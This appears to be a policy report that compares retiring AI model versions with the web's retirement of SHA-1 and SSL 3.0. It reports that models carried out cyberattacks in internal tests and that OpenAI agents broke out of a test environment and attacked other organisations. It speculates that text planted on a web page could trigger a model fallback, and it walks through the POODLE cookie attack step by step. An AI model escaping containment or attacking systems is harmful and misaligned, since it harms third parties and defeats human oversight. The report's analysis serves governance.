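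A newer model may also do more damage when its safeguards fail. The expected harm from a fault is roughly the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the harm from each success. In the sandbox example, the new version's rate is a thirteenth of the old one's, so with the same number of opportunities its expected harm would be lower unless each incident did more than 13 times as much harm. That seems unlikely for two versions released a few months apart, but less clearly so for a customer moving from a model several years old to one that can find serious software vulnerabilities by itself.

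In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for harms such as models interfering with an organisation's systems or decisions, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The company cited recent security incidents, including some in which three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. By then it was already using two more capable successors to Mythos 5 internally. New versions had not reduced the overall risk, though the higher rating does not mean that the successors behaved worse.

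In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's own checks had worked, but the case shows a problem with setting retirement dates far ahead. If OpenAI had promised to shut down an older model in October, expecting GPT-6.1 Astra to replace it, it would have had to break the promise, release a model it considered unsafe or send customers to some other model. The SHA-1 migration avoided this problem because SHA-256 was ready long before browsers refused SHA-1.

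A new version of a model can score better on average and still be worse for some customers. Suppose an index gives equal weight to five safety tests, and the new version gains five points on each of four tests but loses 15 on the fifth. Its overall score rises by one point. If the fifth test is about self-harm, a customer that runs a counselling service would be moving its users to a more dangerous model, while a customer whose product only sorts invoices would not notice the difference.

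Changing the hash function changed nothing else about a website, so website owners never had to consider side effects. A new model version can answer any request differently, including requests unrelated to the fault that led to the old version's retirement. The developer can check whether the attack that worked on the old version still works on the new one. Customers are usually better placed to test whether the new version is safe for their own users, so they need access to it long enough before the cutoff to run those tests.

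## What happens when two sides no longer share a version

Withdrawing an old method breaks any software that supports nothing newer, but attackers can exploit the method if it is kept. Both happened on the web between 2014 and 2017. Which did more harm depended largely on how a browser and a server chose a common version and who could interfere with that choice.

### How a browser and a server agree

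Browsers and servers encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, the successor to SSL. The versions in use in 2014 were SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0, TLS 1.1 and TLS 1.2. Before a page loads, the two sides exchange a few short messages, called a handshake:

1. The browser sends the number of the newest version it supports and a list of encryption methods it can use.
2. The server replies with the newest version that both sides support and picks a method from the list.
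3. The server sends its certificate, usually with the intermediate certificates above it.
4. The browser checks the certificates. The two sides agree on a secret key, and each sends a value computed from all the earlier messages. If someone altered a message on the way, the values do not match and the connection fails.

The TLS version alone does not show which signatures a browser can check. TLS 1.2, published in 2008, added a field where the browser lists the hash functions and signature methods it accepts, so a server with two certificates can send one the browser can check. Older versions had no such field. Internet Explorer on Windows XP never supported anything newer than TLS 1.0. It could read SHA-256 certificates once the owner had installed the third service pack, but its handshake did not show whether the owner had done so.

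Certificate switching, which meant choosing between a SHA-256 and a SHA-1 certificate for each visitor, therefore involved guesswork. Cloudflare tried to recognise each browser from details of its connection, and Prince wrote that Mozilla had helped to test the method. If the server wrongly sent an old browser a SHA-256 certificate, the visitor saw an error page. A modern browser that received a SHA-1 certificate might show a warning or, after the cutoff, an error.

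Few sites did this without help. In December 2015 Cloudflare turned on switching for all its paying customers, including about 4,000 of the 100,000 most popular websites. Prince found only 37 other sites in the top 100,000 that did the same. Alibaba or Facebook owned 15 of them, and nine had let their SHA-1 certificates expire.

### What the upgrades broke

When Firefox 43 began rejecting new SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, people behind some traffic-inspecting appliances lost access to every secure site. Some antivirus programs caused the same problem, according to Mozilla's *Unable to access secure (HTTPS) sites in Firefox 43*.

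The affected copies of Firefox also could not download the fix, because Firefox fetched updates only over encrypted connections. According to Mozilla's *Man-in-the-Middle Interfering with Increased Security* (2016), these users had to download Firefox again with another browser or an unaffected copy, and install it by hand. Advanced users could instead change a hidden setting to accept all SHA-1 certificates. Anyone who forgot to change it back was probably not protected by the permanent ban a year later.

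By 6 January Mozilla had released a version of Firefox that accepted new SHA-1 certificates again, though it said it was still committed to removing them. Developers of Tor Browser, a modified Firefox for anonymous browsing, wanted to keep the ban in their version, according to gk's task *Make sure certificates signed with SHA-1 are not accepted anymore*. A forged certificate posed a greater risk to Tor users, because their traffic passes through computers run by strangers.

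Mozilla could have avoided much of this. In December 2015 Google had announced that Chrome would block new SHA-1 certificates only if they came from a public CA. Inspection tools normally depend on a key that the organisation or the antivirus program has added to the user's computer, so Chrome would keep accepting their certificates. Mozilla limited its 2017 ban in the same way. Before turning on the ban, each copy of Firefox in the gradual rollout also checked that it could still reach Mozilla's servers.

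Removing 1024-bit root keys caused a different problem in programs other than browsers. CAs had prepared by using their old root keys to sign certificates for their newer, stronger keys. Many servers sent one of these certificates so that old software could follow the chain to the old root. Newer software did not need it because its root store already held the stronger key.

Firefox could ignore the extra certificate and end the chain at the stronger key. Some other programs could only follow the chain as the server had sent it. Once the old root was gone, they could not complete it and rejected the site, even though another valid chain existed.

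In *RSA1024 cacert cleanups*, Stenberg (2014) warned users of curl, a popular tool for transferring files, to expect "partial breakage and tears". The cause was that OpenSSL and GnuTLS, two of the main libraries of shared code that curl and many other programs use for encryption, could not search for another certificate chain.

Red Hat's *Compatibility changes related to CA certificates with 1024-bit RSA keys* describes the same limitation of two libraries in Red Hat Enterprise Linux, an operating system for businesses. All kinds of programs on it shared one root store, so following Mozilla would have cut many of them off from working sites. Red Hat kept the 1024-bit keys trusted by default, even for programs that no longer needed them, reasoning that nobody knew of a practical attack. It warned that it might never change this in existing releases. Administrators could remove the keys with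 a command, but had to run it on each machine.

An upgrade could also push people with old devices onto unencrypted connections, as Twitter's security chief had warned. Those people would be less secure than they had been with SHA-1. Prince put the cost of a SHA-1 collision at about $700,000 at the time, while someone on the same network can read unencrypted traffic for almost nothing. How many people this affected is unclear, because Cloudflare counted the browsers that could not read SHA-256 but did not track what their users did next.

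### POODLE

In autumn 2014, three Google researchers showed how much harm continued compatibility could do. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) described an attack on SSL 3.0, a protocol from 1996. Almost nobody needed SSL 3.0 by then, but browsers and servers still supported it for old equipment.

A modern browser and a modern server normally agreed on TLS. But some old servers failed when a browser offered a version they did not recognise, instead of replying with a lower one. Browser makers had worked around this by making browsers retry failed handshakes with older versions, down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

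An attacker who controlled the network, such as the owner of a café's wifi, could exploit these retries by blocking every handshake that offered TLS until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0. The check at the end of the handshake did not catch this, because the browser itself had offered the old version and nobody had altered a message.

SSL 3.0 encrypts data in blocks and fills up the last one with padding, but its integrity check does not cover the padding. The attacker could use this to steal a login cookie, the piece of data that keeps someone signed in to a website:

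1. A script on a page the attacker controls makes the victim's browser send many requests to the website, each containing the cookie.
2. The attacker arranges the length of each request so that the last block is all padding, and replaces that block with a copy of the block that contains an unknown character of the cookie.
3. The server usually rejects the request. About once in 256 attempts, the last byte of the copied block happens to decrypt to the value the server expects, and the server accepts it. The attacker can then calculate the unknown character.

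A 16-character cookie would take about 4,100 requests on average. With the cookie, the attacker could use the victim's account.

Supporting SSL 3.0 for the few old systems that needed it put everyone else at risk, even when the victim and the website both had up-to-date software. The risk arose if both sides still allowed SSL 3.0 and the browser would retry a failed connection.

Switching off SSL 3.0 at either end stopped the attack. For those who could not yet do so, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) standardised a signal. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a dummy entry to its list of encryption methods. An old server ignores the entry and connects as before. An updated server ends the connection if it supports a newer version than the browser has offered, because the retry was unnecessary.

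The signal worked only if both sides had the update. Moeller and Langley allowed browser makers to leave it out when a version was new and the previous one was still safe enough, since a connection using a slightly older version might be better than none. They strongly recommended sending it when falling back to SSL 3.0, whose weakness had no workaround. The main browsers switched off SSL 3.0 over the following months, which ended the danger for their users.

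SHA-1 put a different group at risk, anyone whose software still accepted it. A forger impersonates the website rather than weakening a visitor's connection to it, so the attack can succeed even over the newest version of TLS. A website owner could protect every visitor from POODLE by switching off SSL 3.0, but visitors were safe from a forged SHA-1 certificate only if their own software changed.

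This partly supports certificate switching, in which a server sends SHA-1 certificates only to browsers that can't accept newer ones. Once modern browsers refused SHA-1, switching put only old browsers at risk. But when Cloudflare and Facebook proposed Legacy Validated (LV) certificates, modern browsers were still more than a year from refusing SHA-1, so they were at risk too.

### When a customer asks for a retired model

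Anthropic answers a request for a retired model with a "404" error, the same code websites use for a missing page. Because each request names a version, an attacker cannot make a customer's software switch to an older version by disrupting the network, unless the customer has programmed the software to try an older version after a failure.

The error can affect people who never chose the model's developer. Make, whose customers link apps into automated workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Customers could fix this by picking another model in each affected workflow. Unlike Firefox users in January 2016, they still had access to the fix.

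Software can also check for a coming shutdown. OpenAI includes an optional field for the shutdown date in the data that programs can request about its models. A company that checked this field every day would not have to rely on somebody reading an email.

Automatically substituting another model avoids the error for a missing model, but requests can still fail if the new model doesn't accept the same settings. After Microsoft moved customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, some requests failed because the new model did not accept the old name for the setting that limits an answer's length. Anthropic's newest API version rejects three settings that earlier versions accepted for older models.

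If an old model stays on sale, anyone who wants weaker safeguards can ask for it by name, whereas the POODLE attacker had to get onto the victim's network and force the browser to use SSL 3.0. A signal like Moeller and Langley's would not help, because it relies on client software to report its own retries correctly, and here the danger comes from the person making the request.

The harm may also fall on third parties. If an old version helps a criminal write malware, the owners of the infected computers cannot protect themselves by choosing a newer model. By contrast, a person with an old browser could escape the risk from SHA-1 by changing software. This suggests that the argument for ending compatibility is stronger for a model with a seriously faulty safeguard than it was for SHA-1. It is much weaker when the fault mostly affects the customer who chose the old version, since that customer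 can switch.

### Why Fable 5 passes requests to an older model

Anthropic deliberately sends some requests from a newer model to an older one. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) says this applied to both biology and cybersecurity at launch. Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

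This looks like a protocol downgrade, because the newer version does not respond and an older one takes over. The table shows how the two differ.

| | Browser retrying with SSL 3.0 | Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Any failed handshake | A block by a safety classifier |
| Effect of a network fault or overload | Can trigger the retry | Does not trigger the fallback |
| What the older version lacks | Protection for the user | Some of the newer model's abilities |
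| Whether the user can see it | Usually not | Yes, through a notice or the name of the model in the response |

The most important difference is that SSL 3.0 handled the same passwords and cookies as TLS with less protection, whereas Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic also sets each model's safeguards to match its abilities, so someone who triggers the fallback on purpose should get less dangerous help than Fable 5 could have given without its safeguards.

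Falling back to another model withholds help only if that model is less capable. In June 2026 Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could write the same demonstration code that had led to Fable 5's suspension, so the fallback withholds very little for such requests. The gap in biology seems to matter more. Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help there as Fable 5 could. Even so, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August to cut such fallbacks by about 85%, because many of the blocked requests were harmless.

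Anthropic's system also does not retry in some cases where a browser would have. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, customers see the original error if Fable 5 is overloaded, and a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded. API customers get a refusal unless they ask for the fallback in their requests. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback is on by default, but users can turn it off.

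Anthropic was at first less open about its limits on AI research. When it dropped those hidden limits, it said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would visibly send such requests to Opus 4.8 (quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden reduction would have been more like POODLE for the user, who could not have told that the answer was worse than it should have been.

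One remaining resemblance is that text the user never typed can cause a switch, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the older model until the user changes it back. Someone could perhaps plant text on a web page to move a stranger's conversation to Opus 4.8, which would help an attacker if that model were easier to manipulate. This is an inference from how the system works, and no such attack is known.

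The fallback also gives Anthropic a reason to keep an old model running. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 send some blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 too, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Anthropic may retire Opus 4.8 as early as 28 May 2027, 12 days before the earliest retirement date for Fable 5. If someone found a serious fault in Opus 4.8 before then, retiring it would also leave customers of newer models with refusals on those topics until Anthropic chose another fallback.

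### Checking a decision after the model has gone

Retirement can also make old decisions harder to check. Suppose a company uses a model to approve or decline applications, and an applicant complains after the model is retired. The company's records contain the decision, but a reviewer would need to run the model again to find out whether a higher income would have changed it.

A replacement model may not give the same answers as the old one. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compared decisions on 50 cases by models on Groq, a service that hosts open-weight models. Llama 3.3 70B approved 23 cases, while GPT-OSS 120B, one of the replacements Groq recommended for it, approved only six. The two disagreed on 19 cases, or 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 52%. In 18 of those, the old model approved and the new one declined.

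Random variation explains little of this disagreement. When four models each decided 50 cases three times, the model gave the same decision all three times in 196 of the 200 pairings of model and case. But Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison after the data were in, and the newer model had different settings for reasoning and answer length, which may account for some of the disagreement. The results also do not show which model made better decisions.

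Another recommended replacement reversed 64% of decisions, but the old model in that pair had approved 49 of the 50 cases. A judge that approves almost everything will reach different decisions from any stricter one, so the 64% figure is weak evidence about replacements in general.

Keeping records does not solve the problem. Ku and Siddiqui point out that EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep certain documents for ten years, and logs under their control for at least six months, but does not require them to keep the model available. In a sample of 22 retirements, models had lasted a median of about 16 months.

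Old signatures are easier to check than old model decisions. Anyone with the file, the signature and the public key can still check a SHA-1 signature, because the method is public, even if browsers refuse to. But a valid signature now proves less, because one created after collisions became practical might also match a different file. Retiring a model doesn't change how good its past decisions were, but outsiders may have no way to reproduce them.

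Open weights avoid this difficulty because a reviewer could still download Llama 3.3 and run it elsewhere. For a closed model, the reviewer needs the developer's help. A developer that has kept the weights could run the reviewer's questions privately, without putting the model back on sale. Companies that cannot count on this help could use the notice period to test how small changes to a case affect the old model's decisions, and keep the results with their records.

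## Who is able to switch an old version off

A cutoff date works only if somebody can enforce it. On the web, a few browser makers could do this, because a website's certificate is useless once browsers reject it. Nobody has quite the same power over AI models. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, but it may have less control over the versions that cloud companies sell, and it has none over weights that people have downloaded.

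### What browser makers could enforce

Rules did not stop some certificate authorities (CAs) from issuing weak certificates. Under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, every 1024-bit website certificate issued since mid-2012 should have expired by the end of 2013. In *RSA keysize violations*, Stradling (2014) told the Forum's mailing list on 8 January that "at least 2 CAs haven't yet noticed".

Stradling, who worked for a rival CA, Comodo, had found four new 1024-bit certificates. The Turkish CA e-Guven had issued two of them, for a bank and a university, with start dates of 2 and 6 January. The Czech CA I.CA had issued the other two for its own sites, and Stradling conceded that these might count as test certificates. Both CAs had also left out several required fields, so they were probably neglecting the rules in general rather than just missing a deadline.

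The Forum could not stop either CA from signing, but root store maintainers could make the signatures useless. Microsoft and Mozilla both trusted e-Guven's root key, but only Microsoft trusted I.CA's, so I.CA's certificates could work in Internet Explorer and fail in Firefox regardless of the Forum's rules. Browser makers later used this power deliberately when they programmed their browsers to reject SHA-1 certificates issued after the deadline. Mozilla also stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign after WoSign backdated some certificates.

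Browser makers had more influence when they acted together, which avoided Sleevi's first mover problem. If only one browser rejects a site, the owner can tell visitors to use another instead of buying a new certificate. By November 2016, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft had all announced that they would reject SHA-1, with planned dates a few weeks apart, which left owners with few browsers to recommend. But according to InfoQ, Apple's newest desktop system only hid the green padlock on SHA-1 sites, and Apple gave no date for rejecting them.

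Browser makers could not force private networks to stop using SHA-1, and Google, Mozilla and Microsoft all let organisations keep using it there. An organisation that manages its own computers decides what they trust and can hold back an update that breaks its internal sites. Browser makers also could not change devices that no longer received updates, which kept their existing root stores.

Stradling could catch the two CAs because a website sends its certificate to every visitor. People who use a chatbot or an automated service usually cannot tell which model version is answering them, so outsiders would find it harder to notice that a company was still using a faulty one.

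### Developers and resellers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control than any browser maker had, because it can switch the model off without persuading customers to update or coordinating with other companies. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user within hours.

An AI developer earns money from the version it would be switching off. Browser makers did not sell the certificates they rejected, and certificate authorities (CAs) and website owners paid to replace them. This suggests that an AI developer is like a CA that also maintains the only root store, so it can act faster than browser makers could, but the revenue it would lose gives it more reason to delay.

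Cloud companies that resell a model set their own retirement dates. The table compares the developers' dates with those Microsoft listed for Foundry in June 2026, some of which may have changed since.

| Version | Developer's own API | Microsoft | Microsoft's date compared with the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 23 October 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 22 days earlier |
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | 16 October 2026 | 56 days earlier |
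| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 19 October 2026 | 42 days earlier |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 | 57 days later |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 23 July 2026 | 15 May 2027 | 296 days later |

Microsoft also changed its retirement date for the original GPT-4o several times. In March 2025 its public website gave "no earlier than June 30, 2025", according to a customer's question on the company's support forum (Zhai (2025), in *Clarification on GPT-4o (2024-05-13) Model Retirement Date*). A later answer on Microsoft Q&A gave 31 March 2026 for the standard service. By June 2026 the listed date was 1 October, presumably for customers whom Microsoft had not already moved in March. That was 15 months after the June 2025 date.

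Some of Microsoft's customers get an extra year. Companies that fine-tuned the August 2024 version of GPT-4o can run their customised models until October 2027, a year after the base model retires. US government customers can use GPT-4.1 until 14 October 2027, according to Microsoft's separate list for its government cloud, a year longer than other customers.

For a routine retirement, these differences do little harm and give customers more choice. But if a version has a faulty safeguard, they mean the developer's announcement may not end the exposure. OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1 Codex was due to stay on Microsoft's service for almost ten months after OpenAI shut it down on its own service.

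A developer can probably switch off a version everywhere in an emergency, since the suspension of Fable 5 also applied to customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But a government ordered that suspension, and the contracts that would govern a less urgent case are mostly private.

Databricks, which sells data software and access to other companies' models, gives customers 30 or 90 days before a model is retired, under its *AI models maintenance policy*. If the model's developer allows less time, Databricks tries to make up the difference by sending requests to a similar model. For example, if a developer gives two weeks' notice, Databricks redirects requests for another two weeks, after which requests fail.

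Databricks redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro from 26 March to 7 June 2026. It redirects requests only if the replacement costs the same and works with customers' existing software, so the replacement is usually a minor upgrade.

This could work well for a model with a faulty safeguard. The old model stops running on the developer's date, and customers still get their 30 days to test the replacement and change their software. But the conditions limit how often Databricks can do this. If the only safer model costs more or does not support the old settings, customers lose the service as soon as the developer withdraws the old model.

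Resellers can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Databricks listed Claude Sonnet 4 as retiring on 9 October 2026, almost four months after Anthropic's date of 15 June. Databricks does not explain how it kept the model, but it may have relied on a cloud company that was still running it.

When a customer buys dedicated capacity of the kind OpenAI offers, the developer or cloud company still runs the servers and could switch the model off at any time, but it has promised the customer not to. The contract determines whether a safety fault releases it from that promise.

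### Open weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are openly published. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who says that such weights "are shared globally in minutes" and that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. The article argues that governments must still find some way to restrict dangerous open models, because safety reviews would otherwise have no force.

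Companies that host open models can at least stop offering them. Databricks stopped serving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to its last customers in May 2026, and Microsoft planned to do so on 13 June. These were ordinary retirements and did not affect downloaded copies.

Even so, withdrawing a large model from the main hosts would make it harder to use. Llama 3.1 405B needs a server with several expensive graphics processors, and many businesses that use a model that size rent it from a host. Khawam (2026) thinks export controls on open models can still work "at the right chokepoints" (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

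Hosts may be the closest equivalent to browser makers for open models. They can refuse to run an old version for ordinary customers, though they cannot delete anyone's copy, just as Mozilla could not delete anyone's certificate. The comparison is weaker for criminals, who can run a copy privately.

According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, the US government has considered ways to put pressure on hosts, including an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Browser makers faced no such united opposition over SHA-1.

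### European law

The European Union has the clearest legal power over a model that is already on sale. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The relevant text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of three things:

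- take measures to comply with its obligations under the Act;
- reduce a risk, if the Commission has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could do harm across the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second item requires an evaluation first. The text sets no separate test for a recall, such as a failure rate or a level of harm. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also reaches products that customers already have. Switching off the servers of a hosted model does both. For open weights, a withdrawal could stop the provider from distributing more copies, but the article does not explain how the provider would recall copies that other people have downloaded.

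The Commission's AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A developer could use this procedure to keep a faulty version on sale by committing to repair its safeguard. It would then be legally required to make the repair, which customers can only ask for.

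The Commission has talked about recalls but does not appear to have requested one. On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked other organisations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

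By 6 December, the EU had only requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open in December or January, but they would not settle how the power applies to an old version with a failed safeguard, because the incidents happened during internal testing. The Act exempts research, and in October lawyers were already disputing whether it covered these cases (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

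### The American export-control order

The United States has no law that lets the government recall a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department, treats the step as unprecedented.

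Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The export here was any use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 by a foreign national, even inside the United States.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce had this authority. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from everywhere.
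2. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology.
3. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code.
4. Commerce has previously said that potential access to technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

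Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes work back from a finished piece of ordinary software to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as an export of this kind. A company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5.

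Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). House members asked about its legal basis within a week. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) described the order as "a significant new application" of export control powers.

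The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If the company builds such a check, a similar order would leave the model running for Americans, who could exploit the fault as easily as anyone else.

Being the only company cut off also had a commercial cost for Anthropic. Lawfare reports that the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and promoted it as a model any business could download and run regardless of borders. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could have cut off customers who moved to it.

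### Proposals for a regular shutdown power

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. That executive order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic made the system voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and waited for approval before launching it fully.

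In the article, Adam Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that its action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to doing so in secret, particularly when the administration was already in a legal fight with the company. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

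In October the government still had not published its review system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, says outsiders do not know which models it covers. The system is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. That standard rises with each release, so an old version would probably fall outside the system even if its safeguards no longer worked.

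Two proposals in Congress would create an explicit power to shut models down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to maintain the technical ability to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow, suspend or stop a model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

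Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the shutdown order would be available when a model in use causes catastrophic harm, and that ignoring it could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from such a model. The order may suit an emergency, but most safeguard faults, such as Claude Opus 4.6 producing sexual text, fall far short of catastrophic harm.

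Senators were negotiating a broader bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care, and let the federal government block unsafe models. If it passed in that form, states might lose the chance to create their own shutdown powers.

Unlike Microsoft's 2013 announcement, none of these powers gives customers a date to plan around. The European power and the proposed American ones deal with a particular model after a problem has appeared, though they could put pressure on a developer that refuses to act.

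### Whether AI needs its own CA/Browser Forum

The closest candidate is the group of companies drafting the jailbreak severity scale with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted the scale partly because governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act. It also promised to begin repairs, or "preliminary mitigations", as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the worst kind, but it has not tied any severity level to a retirement date.

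The group includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell access to other companies' models and could refuse to host a faulty version, as browser makers refused certificates. But they earn money when customers use that version. A cloud company that dropped it alone would also face the first-mover problem, which an agreed date would ease.

There is a good argument that a developer does not need such a body. The CA/Browser Forum existed because CAs, browser makers and website owners each controlled only part of the system. A developer that hosts its own model controls nearly all of its system and can retire a version without asking its rivals. It would probably lose few customers, since only 8% of the projects that replaced a retired model in Kim's data switched to another company. Waiting for a committee could leave people exposed for longer. Even on the web, the Forum's Ballot 118 mostly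 confirmed the date that Microsoft alone had set 11 months earlier for ending the issuance of SHA-1 certificates.

This argument is convincing for emergencies, when speed matters most and the developer already wants to act, but less so when the developer would rather wait. Anthropic could have announced a retirement date for Opus 4.6 after the reports of August 2026, but it did not do so that autumn. A certificate authority in that position would have had to deal with browser makers who did not share its revenue and could reject its certificates.

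An outside body could help without having the power to switch anything off. It could publish how long a version may stay on sale after a fault of a given severity, and hosts could write that limit into their contracts with developers. If the safeguards of a version like GPT-5.1 Codex failed, it would then have the same final date on every service, instead of two dates almost ten months apart.
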